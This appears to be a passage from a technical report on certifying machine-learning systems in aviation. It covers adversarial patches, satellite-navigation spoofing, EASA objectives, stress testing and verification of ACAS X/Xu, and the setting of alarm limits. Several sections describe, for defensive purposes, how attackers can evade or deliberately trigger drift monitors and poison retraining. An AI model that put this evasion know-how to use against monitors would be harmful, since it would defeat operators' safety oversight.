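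However, Woo and Lee's printed patches worked from 40 to 60 metres away without access to the camera or computer. Woo and Lee needed the detector's parameters to design the patches, but an attacker may not always need the exact model. In *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection*, patches succeeded more than 65 percent of the time on average across variants of the same detector. This is compatible with Quaranta's result, since variants of one design are more alike than an old detector and a new one. An airline that uses a modified public detector should therefore not rely on keeping the model secret to prevent attacks.

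The objection is much weaker for radio signals. Airline crews have reported jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation over the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic, and the interference has spread in recent years. The people responsible don't need to know anything about machine-learning models, and most are probably not trying to fool one, but the false positions still affect any model that uses them.

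This suggests testing false radio signals first, then patterns in the scene. White-box tests on digital images still give a pessimistic bound and help compare two designs. They also need few resources to run, but they do not measure how likely an attack is.

### Evading and triggering drift alarms

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) studies how changes can escape detectors that compare two windows of data. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 flights with the 100 before them, and someone alters the data for ten flights in every hundred, always at the same positions in the sequence. Both windows always contain ten altered flights, so the detector finds no difference.

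In simulations by Hinder and colleagues, a repeating change of this kind escaped a detector with two sliding windows of 100 examples. Detectors whose reference window kept growing caught it in at least nine out of ten runs. Running both kinds together helps because the attacker then has to find a change that neither can detect. Hinder and colleagues also suspect such changes are fragile because they depend on exact timing. An attacker would find this timing hard to control in real traffic.

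Because of the cap that keeps one thunderstorm from triggering the arrival predictor's CUSUM, a three-day attack that starts when the sum is at zero would stay below the alarm limit, however large the errors. A separate alarm for very large errors would catch such an attack. A small, lasting attack can also stay hidden for a long time, but it can do only limited damage. For example, a bias of 21 seconds per flight takes an average of 139 days to detect, but would hardly matter to most airlines.

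Yang and colleagues tested attacks that targeted a classifier and a drift detector at the same time. Their detectors score individual files, which makes them closer to an out-of-distribution monitor than to a CUSUM. Analysts inspected the 500 most unusual of about 6,200 files. An attack succeeded only if the classifier accepted the malicious file and the file's drift score would have kept it out of those 500. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data.

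Larger changes fooled the classifier more often, but beyond a certain size they made the files look so unusual that one of the detectors caught more of them, and the attack's overall success rate fell. A second detector was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal values, probably because moving a file deep into the "harmless" category also made it look typical of that category. This is a reason to prefer a monitor that does not depend on the runway detector's own network.

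Nwokoye and colleagues ran drift detectors in a study of evasion attacks, comparing ordinary models with models hardened by adversarial training. The detectors' alarms appear to come from unaltered data. If so, they show how hardening affects a drift detector but not whether it detects an attack. One detector, which measures the distance between errors, raised 10 alarms on one ordinary model and 7 on its hardened version. Fewer alarms did not mean better performance, because the hardened model's accuracy was lower and less steady. DDM, which monitors the error rate, raised more alarms on the hardened version.

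Whether a drift detector would catch the attack probably depends on how many records the attacker alters. The attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy from 99.6 to 83.4 percent. If the attacker altered every record, the error rate would rise about fortyfold, and any detector with access to the true outcomes should detect the change. If the attacker altered one record in a hundred, the error rate would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.56 percent.

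An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm, because if an alarm switches the system to its fallback, false alarms can take a working model out of service. Under a rule of three alarms in a row, disturbing the camera for a tenth of a second could switch off the runway detector for the rest of the approach. The 61-alarm rule would make this harder, but it requires a two-second wait.

If an alarm leads to retraining, an attacker can use it to poison the next version. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the most unusual files went into the new training set, so files designed to look unusual would be chosen first. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful, because the retrained drift detector learned to place them further from ordinary harmless files. Engineers should not rely on this effect, which is a property of one kind of detector. Before retraining an arrival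 predictor after an alarm, they should check whether the new data came from real changes in traffic or from spoofing.

### EASA's information-security objectives

EASA's March 2024 guidance contains three information-security objectives for machine learning. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies security risks that could affect safety, including those specific to machine learning. Under IS-02, it documents how it will reduce those risks. IS-03 requires evidence that the protections work.

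For IS-01, EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack. Evasion means making small changes to inputs that cause large changes in outputs, and poisoning means altering training data. In an "oracle" attack, someone submits many carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, either to copy the model or to prepare another attack. The arrival predictor could be exposed to an oracle attack if an airline account lets someone change a flight plan and see how the prediction changes. EASA does not list slowdown attacks among these, but an applicant could include them in the risks under IS-01.

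For evidence under IS-03, EASA refers to tests with adversarial cases and gives one example of a technique for detecting poisoning before a model enters service. The objectives set no budget *e* and no minimum accuracy under attack, so an applicant could pass its own test by choosing a very small budget or a weak search, unless the reviewer asks why those choices match the threat model.

For airborne systems, these objectives build on AMC 20-42, EASA's guidance on security risks to aircraft. EASA suggests that other parts of aviation can use the same principles until they have their own guidance. Separate European regulations cover the security of the organisations that design, produce and maintain the systems, which matters for poisoning because these organisations handle the training data.

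EASA acknowledges that no generally recognised protection works in all cases, and that protections for machine-learning systems may weaken faster than those for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore asks designers to make the system fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. A frozen runway detector stays vulnerable to a newly published attack until a new version gains approval, so the aircraft needs a fallback that the same attack cannot disable.

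## Searching for rare failures and proving limits on behaviour

Dangerous combinations of events can also arise without an attacker. For example, two aircraft may cross in altitude just as their pilots begin to react to a warning. Engineers can use a simulator to search for such combinations, or try to prove that none exists within stated limits.

### Why random simulation finds few failures

Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in one simulated encounter in a million, so that *p* = 0.000001. The chance that *N* random encounters include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For that chance to reach 95 percent, engineers need

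$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} = 3{,}000{,}000$$

A single failure tells them little about the failure rate, and measuring the rate takes many more runs:

| Aim | Random runs needed |
|---|---|
| A 50 percent chance of seeing one failure | 0.7 million |
| A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one | 3 million |
| Estimating the failure rate to within 20 percent | about 100 million |
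| Showing that a new version fails 20 percent less often | about 350 million per version |

These numbers are manageable when the simulator only has to move two aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of ACAS X with the older system, TCAS, that used 75 million encounters. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, happened in one encounter in 2,300 with TCAS and one in 2,800 with ACAS X.

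The runway detector is much slower to simulate. At 10 milliseconds a frame, the neural network takes 54 seconds to process the 5,400 frames of one approach. Three million approaches would take one processor about five years, not counting the time to draw the images.

### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

In adaptive stress testing, a program chooses the disturbances in a simulation and learns which choices lead to failure. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X:

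1. They drew a starting situation for two aircraft from a statistical model of radar data.
2. For each simulated second, the program chose how the pilots flew when they were not following a warning, including turns, climbs and changes of speed.
3. The simulator moved the aircraft and ran ACAS X on both. Pilots obeyed a first warning after five seconds and later ones after three.
4. The program lost points for unlikely manoeuvres.
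5. At the end, it earned a bonus for a near mid-air collision. If there was none, it lost points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft had missed each other.
6. It repeated the encounter 2,000 times, returning more often to choices that had scored well.

If *x* is the disturbance at each step, *s* the situation, *R* the bonus and *d* the miss distance, the total score is

$$G = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if a failure occurs} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

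Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. Three turns with a probability of 0.1 each lower the score by 6.9 points, while one violent swerve with a probability of one in a million lowers it by 13.8. Without this penalty, the program could steer one aircraft into the other at the last moment, which no warning system could prevent.

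The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss of 800 feet scores better than one of 3,000. The unit also matters because, in nautical miles, a miss of 800 feet subtracts only 0.13 points from the score. With a small bonus for a collision, the program would then score higher by flying normally and missing than by causing a collision with unusual manoeuvres.

The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one case, ACAS X issued a climb advisory, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot therefore began the climb from below the other aircraft, and ACAS X reversed the advisory too late.

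With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some of these encounters each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then told all three to hold the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

The program chose manoeuvres to cause collisions, so the 18 percent does not measure collision risk. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. The simulator assumed perfect sensors and left out the earlier alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are probably even rarer in practice than in the model.

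Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program for making only one of them fail. Across 2,700 starting situations, it found 10 in which only ACAS X allowed a near mid-air collision and 22 in which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it warns later than TCAS, which also reduces unnecessary warnings. Before replacing a frozen runway detector, engineers could use the same method to look for landing approaches on which the new version fails and the approved one does not.

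Flight tests cannot replace this search. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), development flights use a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft can always stay safely apart. The version of ACAS X for airliners went through two major rounds of these flights, then a nine-month evaluation across the United States. These tests provide good evidence about sensors, pilots and unnecessary alerts, but they can include very few encounters like the ones the search found.

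### Proving a property of one output

Formal verification covers every input in a region, including those that have never been tested. Engineers state a property requiring the output to lie in an acceptable set *Y* for every input *x* in a region *X*.

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

A program called a verifier then looks for an input that breaks the rule. It may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

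Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns. Researchers proposed replacing its tables, which take up over 2 gigabytes, with 45 neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Each network has 300 neurons and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no advice. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

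The difficulty comes from the neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum *z* and outputs max(0, *z*). A neuron is therefore either off, outputting 0, or on, outputting *z*. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating limits. Suppose a neuron computes *z* = *a* − 2*b* + 1, where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 0 and 0.4. Then *z* is always between 0.2 and 2, so the neuron is never off and the verifier can skip that case. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that this made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

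The Reluplex study tested ten properties on the 45 prototype networks. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Researchers still use these properties as a benchmark. It now applies four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In 2026, the annual verifier competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

### Why a safe output does not make a safe flight

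*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety proof must include how the aircraft moves. Even if a network always advises a turn when another aircraft approaches head-on, the aircraft it advises may be too slow to get out of the way, or the network may reverse the turn a few seconds later. A proof that includes the aircraft's motion covers the loop in which advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next advice.

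In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove this for the 45 networks. They made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that they could run the networks on every possible rounded input.

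Bak and Tran then divided all near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, to calculate which earlier situations could have led to it. If they reached a situation where the aircraft were still too far apart for the system to act, the rounded system was unsafe. They then replayed the case without rounding to check whether the original networks also failed.

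Within about a minute, they found near mid-air collisions with the original networks. In one, the system advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to escape. Checking that first output alone would not have revealed a problem. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

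Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, about one run in 88,000 was unsafe. When their altitudes were converging, the rate was about one in 21 million, or roughly seven cases in all. In those cases, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. Someone relying on random simulation alone could easily have concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk.

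They did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes of computing. But the collision at 964 feet per second is just below that range, and even 1,000 feet per second, about 1,100 kilometres an hour, is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also applies only to the rounded system and checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks.

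These results concern early prototype networks, not the tables used in ACAS Xu itself. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could help with certification, because the network then behaves like a large table that engineers can check entry by entry. An operator would have to use the rounded version in flight to benefit from the proof.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The competition for verifiers has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It calculates limits for the whole network on a graphics card and splits the problem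 into smaller ones when the limits are too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92 percent. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's result that none exists is harder to check. The tool in fourth place in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner and none from Vibecheck. An aviation applicant should therefore run at least two independent verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

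Some of the problems are close to real aviation uses. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining life from 400 to 800 sensor values. Verifiers check whether the estimate stays steady when readings change slightly, moves in the right direction when they rise or fall, and stays within a sensible range for given inputs. Engineers could state similar properties for the arrival predictor, for example that a stronger headwind never makes the predicted landing earlier.

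### What scales to camera images

Verifiers can handle large image networks if the region of inputs being checked is small enough. One competition network has 138 million parameters, but the easiest problems for it change only one pixel. Object detectors are harder to verify. For the competition, researchers replaced most of a well-known detector with a much smaller network and shrank its images to 52 by 52 pixels. The runway images in the attack tests were 1,024 by 1,024, with almost 400 times as many pixels.

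Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that classified 84 percent of small everyday photographs correctly. The winning verifier proved that 66 percent would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. When they trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57 and 35 percent.

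A change of a few brightness levels is also unlike most changes that happen in flight. Another competition problem uses camera movement instead, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas an aircraft on approach travels 2.3 metres between frames.

To verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, researchers joined it to a generative network that produces those images. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. A verifier can then check a range of aircraft positions instead of millions of colour values. However, the proof covers only scenes that the generative network can produce, so it would not apply to snow if that network had never learned to produce it.

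### Randomised smoothing

When a network is too large for a proof, randomised smoothing can give a statistical bound. Suppose a classifier decides whether an image contains a runway. Engineers make many copies of the image, add random noise to every colour value in each copy, and take the majority answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would give the majority answer, that answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

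$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here *r* is the length of the alteration, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bound holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap so much that the winner of the vote cannot change.

Engineers have to estimate *p* from a sample, so the bound is statistical. If the classifier finds a runway in all of 1,000 noisy copies, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. With colour values between 0 and 1 and a σ of 0.25, *r* is then 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises *r* only to 0.95.

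A length of 0.62 is very small for a runway image. Spread evenly over all the colour values of a 1,024-by-1,024 image, it changes each one by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Changing a single colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1, its full range, exceeds it, so the bound gives no protection against a printed patch.

The bound also applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so the aircraft would have to run the network many times on each frame. At 10 milliseconds a run, 1,000 runs would take 10 seconds. This basic form also works only for classifiers, whereas a landing system needs the runway's position.

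### EASA's stability and robustness objectives

EASA's March 2024 guidance relies mainly on tests, with formal methods as a possible addition. Under Objective LM-11, the applicant analyses whether small changes in the training data, or a different random starting point for training, would produce a substantially different model.

Under LM-12, the applicant tests the stability of the trained model, for example under sensor noise. The tests have to cover the whole ODD, including ordinary cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases. An edge case has a rare or extreme value of one condition, such as very low sun, and a corner case combines several such values. A singular point is where behaviour may change abruptly, such as the jump from −180 to 180 degrees in ACAS Xu.

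For robustness in adverse conditions, objective LM-13, EASA expects tests in conditions such as snow and fog, on out-of-distribution inputs, and on adversarial cases, which engineers can find with a gradient search or a verifier. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but says that they appear limited to "local evaluations". For a runway detector, this means proving stability in a small neighbourhood around each test image, which leaves the space between those neighbourhoods unchecked. This limit remains for large images in the competition results since 2024, although verifiers can now cover much wider regions for models with few inputs.

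IMP-09 and IMP-10 call for repeating the stability and robustness tests on the version that will run in service. After training, engineers often convert a model to a different number format or move it to a different processor, and a small rounding difference can change an answer close to a limit.

For LM-16, the applicant confirms that the performance tests covered all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters divided into five ranges each give about 9.8 million possible combinations but only 1,125 pairs of ranges, and one test covers 45 of those pairs. Covering every pair therefore takes far fewer tests than covering every combination, but it may still miss a failure that occurs only when a wet runway, low sun and a steep approach are combined. Lee and colleagues found that near mid-air collisions rarely had a single cause, which is a good reason to add a search like theirs to the pair tests.

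### Drift outside a proved region

A proof about a frozen model remains correct because neither the model nor the input region covered by the proof changes. However, the inputs that arrive in service may no longer fall within that region. If an operator of the rounded ACAS Xu networks replaced aircraft that fly at 1,000 feet per second with ones that fly at 964, the old proof would not cover the new aircraft.

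Concept drift can make a proof irrelevant even when every input stays inside the region it covers. At the airport with the new runway, a proof that the arrival predictor is stable would still hold, even though every prediction is four minutes short.

For models with few inputs, a range check can at least detect when inputs leave the region covered by a proof. If the share of flights outside that region rises from 1 to 10 percent, engineers know that the proof covers less of the traffic, even if the predictions have not yet worsened.

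Drift also affects adaptive stress testing, because the penalty for unlikely disturbances depends on how common they were in past traffic. A new route structure may make a once-rare crossing manoeuvre routine. Engineers can use recent traffic data to recalculate the likelihood of failures they have already found, which is much quicker than repeating the search. They would still need a new search to find failures that the old one missed because they were rated too unlikely.

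## Setting alarm limits and deciding what each alarm triggers

An alarm limit is the value of a monitored quantity at which a defined action must follow. EASA lets applicants choose these values. Under objective SA-02 of its March 2024 guidance, the applicant identifies which data to record in service. Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold, and EASA supplies no numbers for any of these.

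The recorded data should reveal problems, worsening trends, and whether the assumptions about the ODD are still true. For the runway detector, the operator could record the detector's output, the monitor's scores, the satellite position and every alarm. Images take far more space. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the 5,400 frames of one approach fill about 17 gigabytes uncompressed. To save space, the operator could keep only the frames around each alarm and some whole approaches chosen at random. It should include the random approaches because the frames around alarms would not reveal errors that the monitor missed.

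For aircraft, EASA suggests treating SA-03 as a candidate certification maintenance requirement, a proposed recurring check that the safety assessment relies on. For example, an airline might have to compare the detector's output with surveyed runway positions every month. Air traffic service providers in Europe must already specify monitoring criteria when they change a system. EASA also suggests repeating the original safety assessment with service data, so the alarm limits should come from that assessment, which starts with how serious a failure would be.

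### Failure rates by severity

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies failures of airliner systems by their effects and gives an acceptable average rate for each class. The last column below adds the number of failure-free hours an operator would need to show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets that rate.

| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
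|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last rate comes from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one can account for only a hundredth of that total.

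The rates are approximate. The FAA accepts a calculated rate up to twice the stated one for major failures, and up to three times for hazardous and catastrophic ones. Meeting the rate is not enough by itself. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a neural network could not be the only safeguard against a crash even if its estimated failure rate were one in a billion.

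Safety assessments normally rely on rigorous development to keep errors out of conventional software, rather than giving it a failure rate. For machine learning, where the assessment needs numbers, EASA expects the performance metrics to yield a conservative estimate of how often the model will fail, though it acknowledges that this is difficult. For now, EASA will not accept machine-learning parts with any items at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures.

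### How much failure-free service proves

The 3/*p* rule for simulation runs also applies to hours in service. If failures happen at a constant rate of *p* per hour, an operator needs about 3/*p* failure-free hours to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than *p*. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years to demonstrate the rate for hazardous failures and 10,000 years for catastrophic failures. A single failure during that time raises the required hours from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

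Drift further weakens service evidence, because the rule assumes a constant failure rate. Suppose a fleet flies 300,000 hours without a failure, and then new approach lights raise the failure rate to one in 10,000 hours. There would be a 74 percent chance of no failures in the next 3,000 hours, which would make the record look better even though the failure rate had risen.

*Safety Performance Management* (2023), guidance from Kenya's aviation authority (KCAA), warns that a low number of serious outcomes can give a false impression of safety and that information about them arrives too late to act on. It recommends also monitoring the conditions and activities that precede accidents. For the runway detector, this means setting the alarm limit on the detector's errors, most of which the monitor will catch before they do harm.

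### From a failure rate to an alarm limit

EASA outlines nine steps from a description of the model to its safety requirements. The shorter calculation below applies the same reasoning to the runway detector, with invented figures. An "error" here means that the position the detector reports is wrong by more than a set distance for at least two seconds. Such errors are therefore much rarer than the single-image errors in the LARD tests.

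1. **Tolerable failure rate.** The failure to prevent is a wrong position that guides the aircraft without any warning. The detector works only in clear daylight, so suppose the safety assessment expects the pilot to notice and recover, and rates the failure as major. The limit is then 1 in 100,000 flight hours. If each flight lasts two hours and has one approach, that is 2 in 100,000 approaches.
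2. **The model's share.** A misaligned camera or a faulty display could cause the same failure. If the model gets half the allowance, its share is 1 in 100,000 approaches.
3. **Credit for the monitor and fallback.** Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of errors in time and the fallback fails once in 100 uses. The share of errors that still cause the failure is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109.
4. **Permitted error rate.** Dividing 1 in 100,000 by 0.109 gives about 9 errors in 100,000 approaches.
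5. **Margin for uncertainty.** The true error rate could be higher than the tests suggest. With a margin of three, the detector has to achieve 3 errors in 100,000 approaches before it enters service.
6. **Alarm limit.** A fleet that makes 150,000 approaches a year should then see 4.5 errors a year on average, compared with 13.5 at the permitted rate. An alarm at the tenth error in a calendar year would be false in 1.7 percent of years. It would catch 86 percent of years at the permitted rate.

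The result depends heavily on the third step. The three monitors in the LARD experiment together caught 48 percent of the detector's errors. Using that figure lowers the permitted error rate from 9 to about 2 in 100,000, which is stricter than the rate the detector was supposed to achieve. Credit for the monitor also assumes that it catches the detector's errors as well in service as it did in tests. EASA asks applicants to check that parts they treat as independent have uncorrelated errors, and a dirty lens could affect both the detector and its monitor. The calculation gives no further credit for the pilot, because the first step already relied on the pilot when rating the failure as major.

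For the fifth step, EASA suggests estimating the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and on new data. General-purpose bounds are too loose for rates this small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for the average of independent results, gives a margin of 0.0014 for a fixed model after a million test approaches, which is 15 times the whole permitted error rate. If the margin is too large, EASA advises constraining the learning process more tightly or changing the system's design.

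EASA also notes that such error figures are averages, which can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 10 percent of approaches are flown in low sun, with an error rate of 21 in 100,000, and the rest have a rate of 1 in 100,000. The average is 3 in 100,000, as required, but the rate in low sun is more than twice the permitted rate. EASA therefore tells applicants to look for regions of the ODD with high error rates and reduce the risk there, for example by restricting use.

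Counting rare errors is a slow way to detect drift. If the error rate triples, the tenth error of the year will usually arrive after about nine months. The size of ordinary errors can give an earlier warning. Suppose position errors follow a normal distribution, and an error of 4.2 standard deviations or more counts towards the limit. If the spread of the errors then grows by only 7 percent, the count triples. Engineers could detect that growth from about 750 approaches, which this fleet makes in two days. But the calculation assumes that large errors come from the same distribution as small ones. A detector that mistakes a taxiway for a runway may show no change in its ordinary errors beforehand, so the count is still necessary.

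### Alert limits and time-to-alert in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation already has a complete set of such numbers. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers check satellite signals, gives them for LPV-200, a type of approach that relies on satellite guidance down to 200 feet:

| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| Vertical alert limit | 35 metres |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 metres |
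| Time-to-alert | 6 seconds |
| Chance of exceeding an alert limit without a timely alert | 2 in 10 million approaches |
| Chance of losing the service, from all causes | 8 in a million per 15 seconds |
| Vertical accuracy | Within 4 metres, 95 percent of the time |

The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate. It is much larger than the normal error because it depends on the harm an error could do. A receiver cannot measure its own position error, so it checks the satellite measurements against each other and raises an alert when they differ by more than a threshold. The limit on lost service keeps designers from setting that threshold so low that false alerts become common. If half of that limit covers the receiver's own alerts, as the chapter describes, it allows about one false alert per 21,000 three-minute approaches. The runway monitor's target of one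 in 1,000 is much looser.

An alarm may need more than one limit. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a reference design for a satellite navigation receiver's calculations, adds a test to keep faults too small to detect reliably from causing vertical errors above 15 metres more than 0.001 percent of the time. A runway detector could likewise have one limit for large errors and a stricter limit on how often moderate errors occur.

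Time-to-alert runs from the moment the error becomes too large until the pilot receives the warning. The *ARAIM milestone 2 report* requires a warning within six seconds. Every part of the system uses some of that time. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* describes how the European system EGNOS divides its time-to-alert among the ground stations that collect signals, the centre that processes them, and the stations and satellite that transmit the result.

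A rule requiring 61 alarms in a row could take too long for the runway detector if it had the same six seconds. The 61 frames span only two seconds, but one missed frame restarts the count. If the monitor flags 90 percent of bad frames, independently of one another, it takes an average of 206 seconds to flag 61 in a row, which is longer than the approach. At 99 percent, it takes an average of 2.8 seconds. A rule requiring 61 alarms in the last 75 frames would tolerate some misses, but engineers would have to measure its false-alarm rate again.

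### Safety indicators and their three alert lines

Airlines and authorities also monitor safety through slower measures, such as incidents per 1,000 flight hours. *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025), the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's guidance for airlines, lists an alert level and a target level for such indicators. The alert level marks unacceptable performance, and the target is the improvement the organisation hopes to achieve.

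The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Alert levels calculation* sets three alert lines at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous period's average. In its example, yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the lines are at 3.5, 4 and 4.5. Two of the four past years were on the lowest line, and four values are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

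According to *Safety Performance Measurement*, a slide presentation on this method, any of these patterns triggers an alert:

- one point above the line at three standard deviations;
- two consecutive points above the line at two;
- three consecutive points above the line at one.

If monthly results are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a given month completes one of these patterns, when nothing has changed, is at most

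$$0.00135 + 0.0228^2 + 0.159^3 \approx 0.006$$

If each indicator has a 0.6 percent chance of a false alert each month, an organisation with 50 independent indicators would see one every three or four months, which is manageable if each alert leads only to an investigation.

Rare events cause more false alerts because their counts do not follow a normal distribution. An indicator for an incident that happens on average once every two months has a false-alert rate of about 2 percent a month. Fifty such indicators would produce about one false alert a month.

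These rules are also slow, taking an average of 11 months to trigger an alert after a lasting rise of one standard deviation. CUSUM needs about as many points to detect the same shift in the arrival predictor, but it gets one every day, so it takes a week and a half. The evaluation period therefore matters more here than the choice of rule.

### Fixed limits, cost-based limits and changes from a baseline

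A fixed limit, such as 35 metres or 9 errors in 100,000 approaches, is based on the harm a failure could do. It stays the same when performance slips, and the operator and the regulator can agree on it in advance. But it requires a known relation between the measurement and the harm, which input tests lack because they detect harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

A limit based on change from a baseline does not need that relation, and it can warn long before performance becomes unacceptable. But the baseline can drift too. In ICAO's example, suppose the incident rate rises by 0.25 every year and the organisation recalculates the alarm lines each year with the same standard deviation. Each year's rate is only half a standard deviation above the last, so it stays below even the lowest line. After seven years the rate is 4.75, above the highest of the original lines. Keeping the original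 baseline alongside the new one would reveal the rise.

A cost-based limit balances the cost of false alarms against the cost of late detection. In the airport example, raising the CUSUM limit from 5 to 6 increases the average run length when nothing has changed from 465 to about 1,290 days, but delays detection of a shift of one standard deviation by two days. If each false alarm costs €5,000 to investigate and one real change happens each year, the higher limit saves about €2,500 a year in false alarms. It is therefore the better choice when an undetected change costs less than about €1,250 a day, or about €9 per minute of prediction error with 100 landings a day and a bias of 1.4 minutes per landing.

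This reasoning suits the arrival predictor, since its errors mostly waste time and money. It suits the runway detector less well because an accident would do enormous harm, its probability is uncertain, and the airline that saves money by reducing false alarms would not bear all of that harm. For the detector, cost should be a factor only in choosing among limits that already meet the safety requirement.

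ICAO's safety management manual, in a version published by Uniting Aviation, allows organisations to set specific targets for some indicators and monitor only the trend in others. For the runway detector, the error count could have a fixed limit, while a change in image brightness from its baseline would trigger only an investigation. Targets can distort the data. KCAA warns that a target for the number of safety reports may discourage people from reporting or encourage trivial reports. An airline that rewards managers for low detector alarm counts would have the same problem.

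### Practical drift and dynamic assurance

An alarm limit depends on the other safeguards working as the safety assessment assumed. People may loosen those safeguards to save time, see no accident, and loosen them further. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call the resulting gap between approved and actual risk "practical drift". Unlike data drift and concept drift, it starts with how people operate the system. The model's inputs and outcomes may not change, so a drift detector that monitors the data could miss it.

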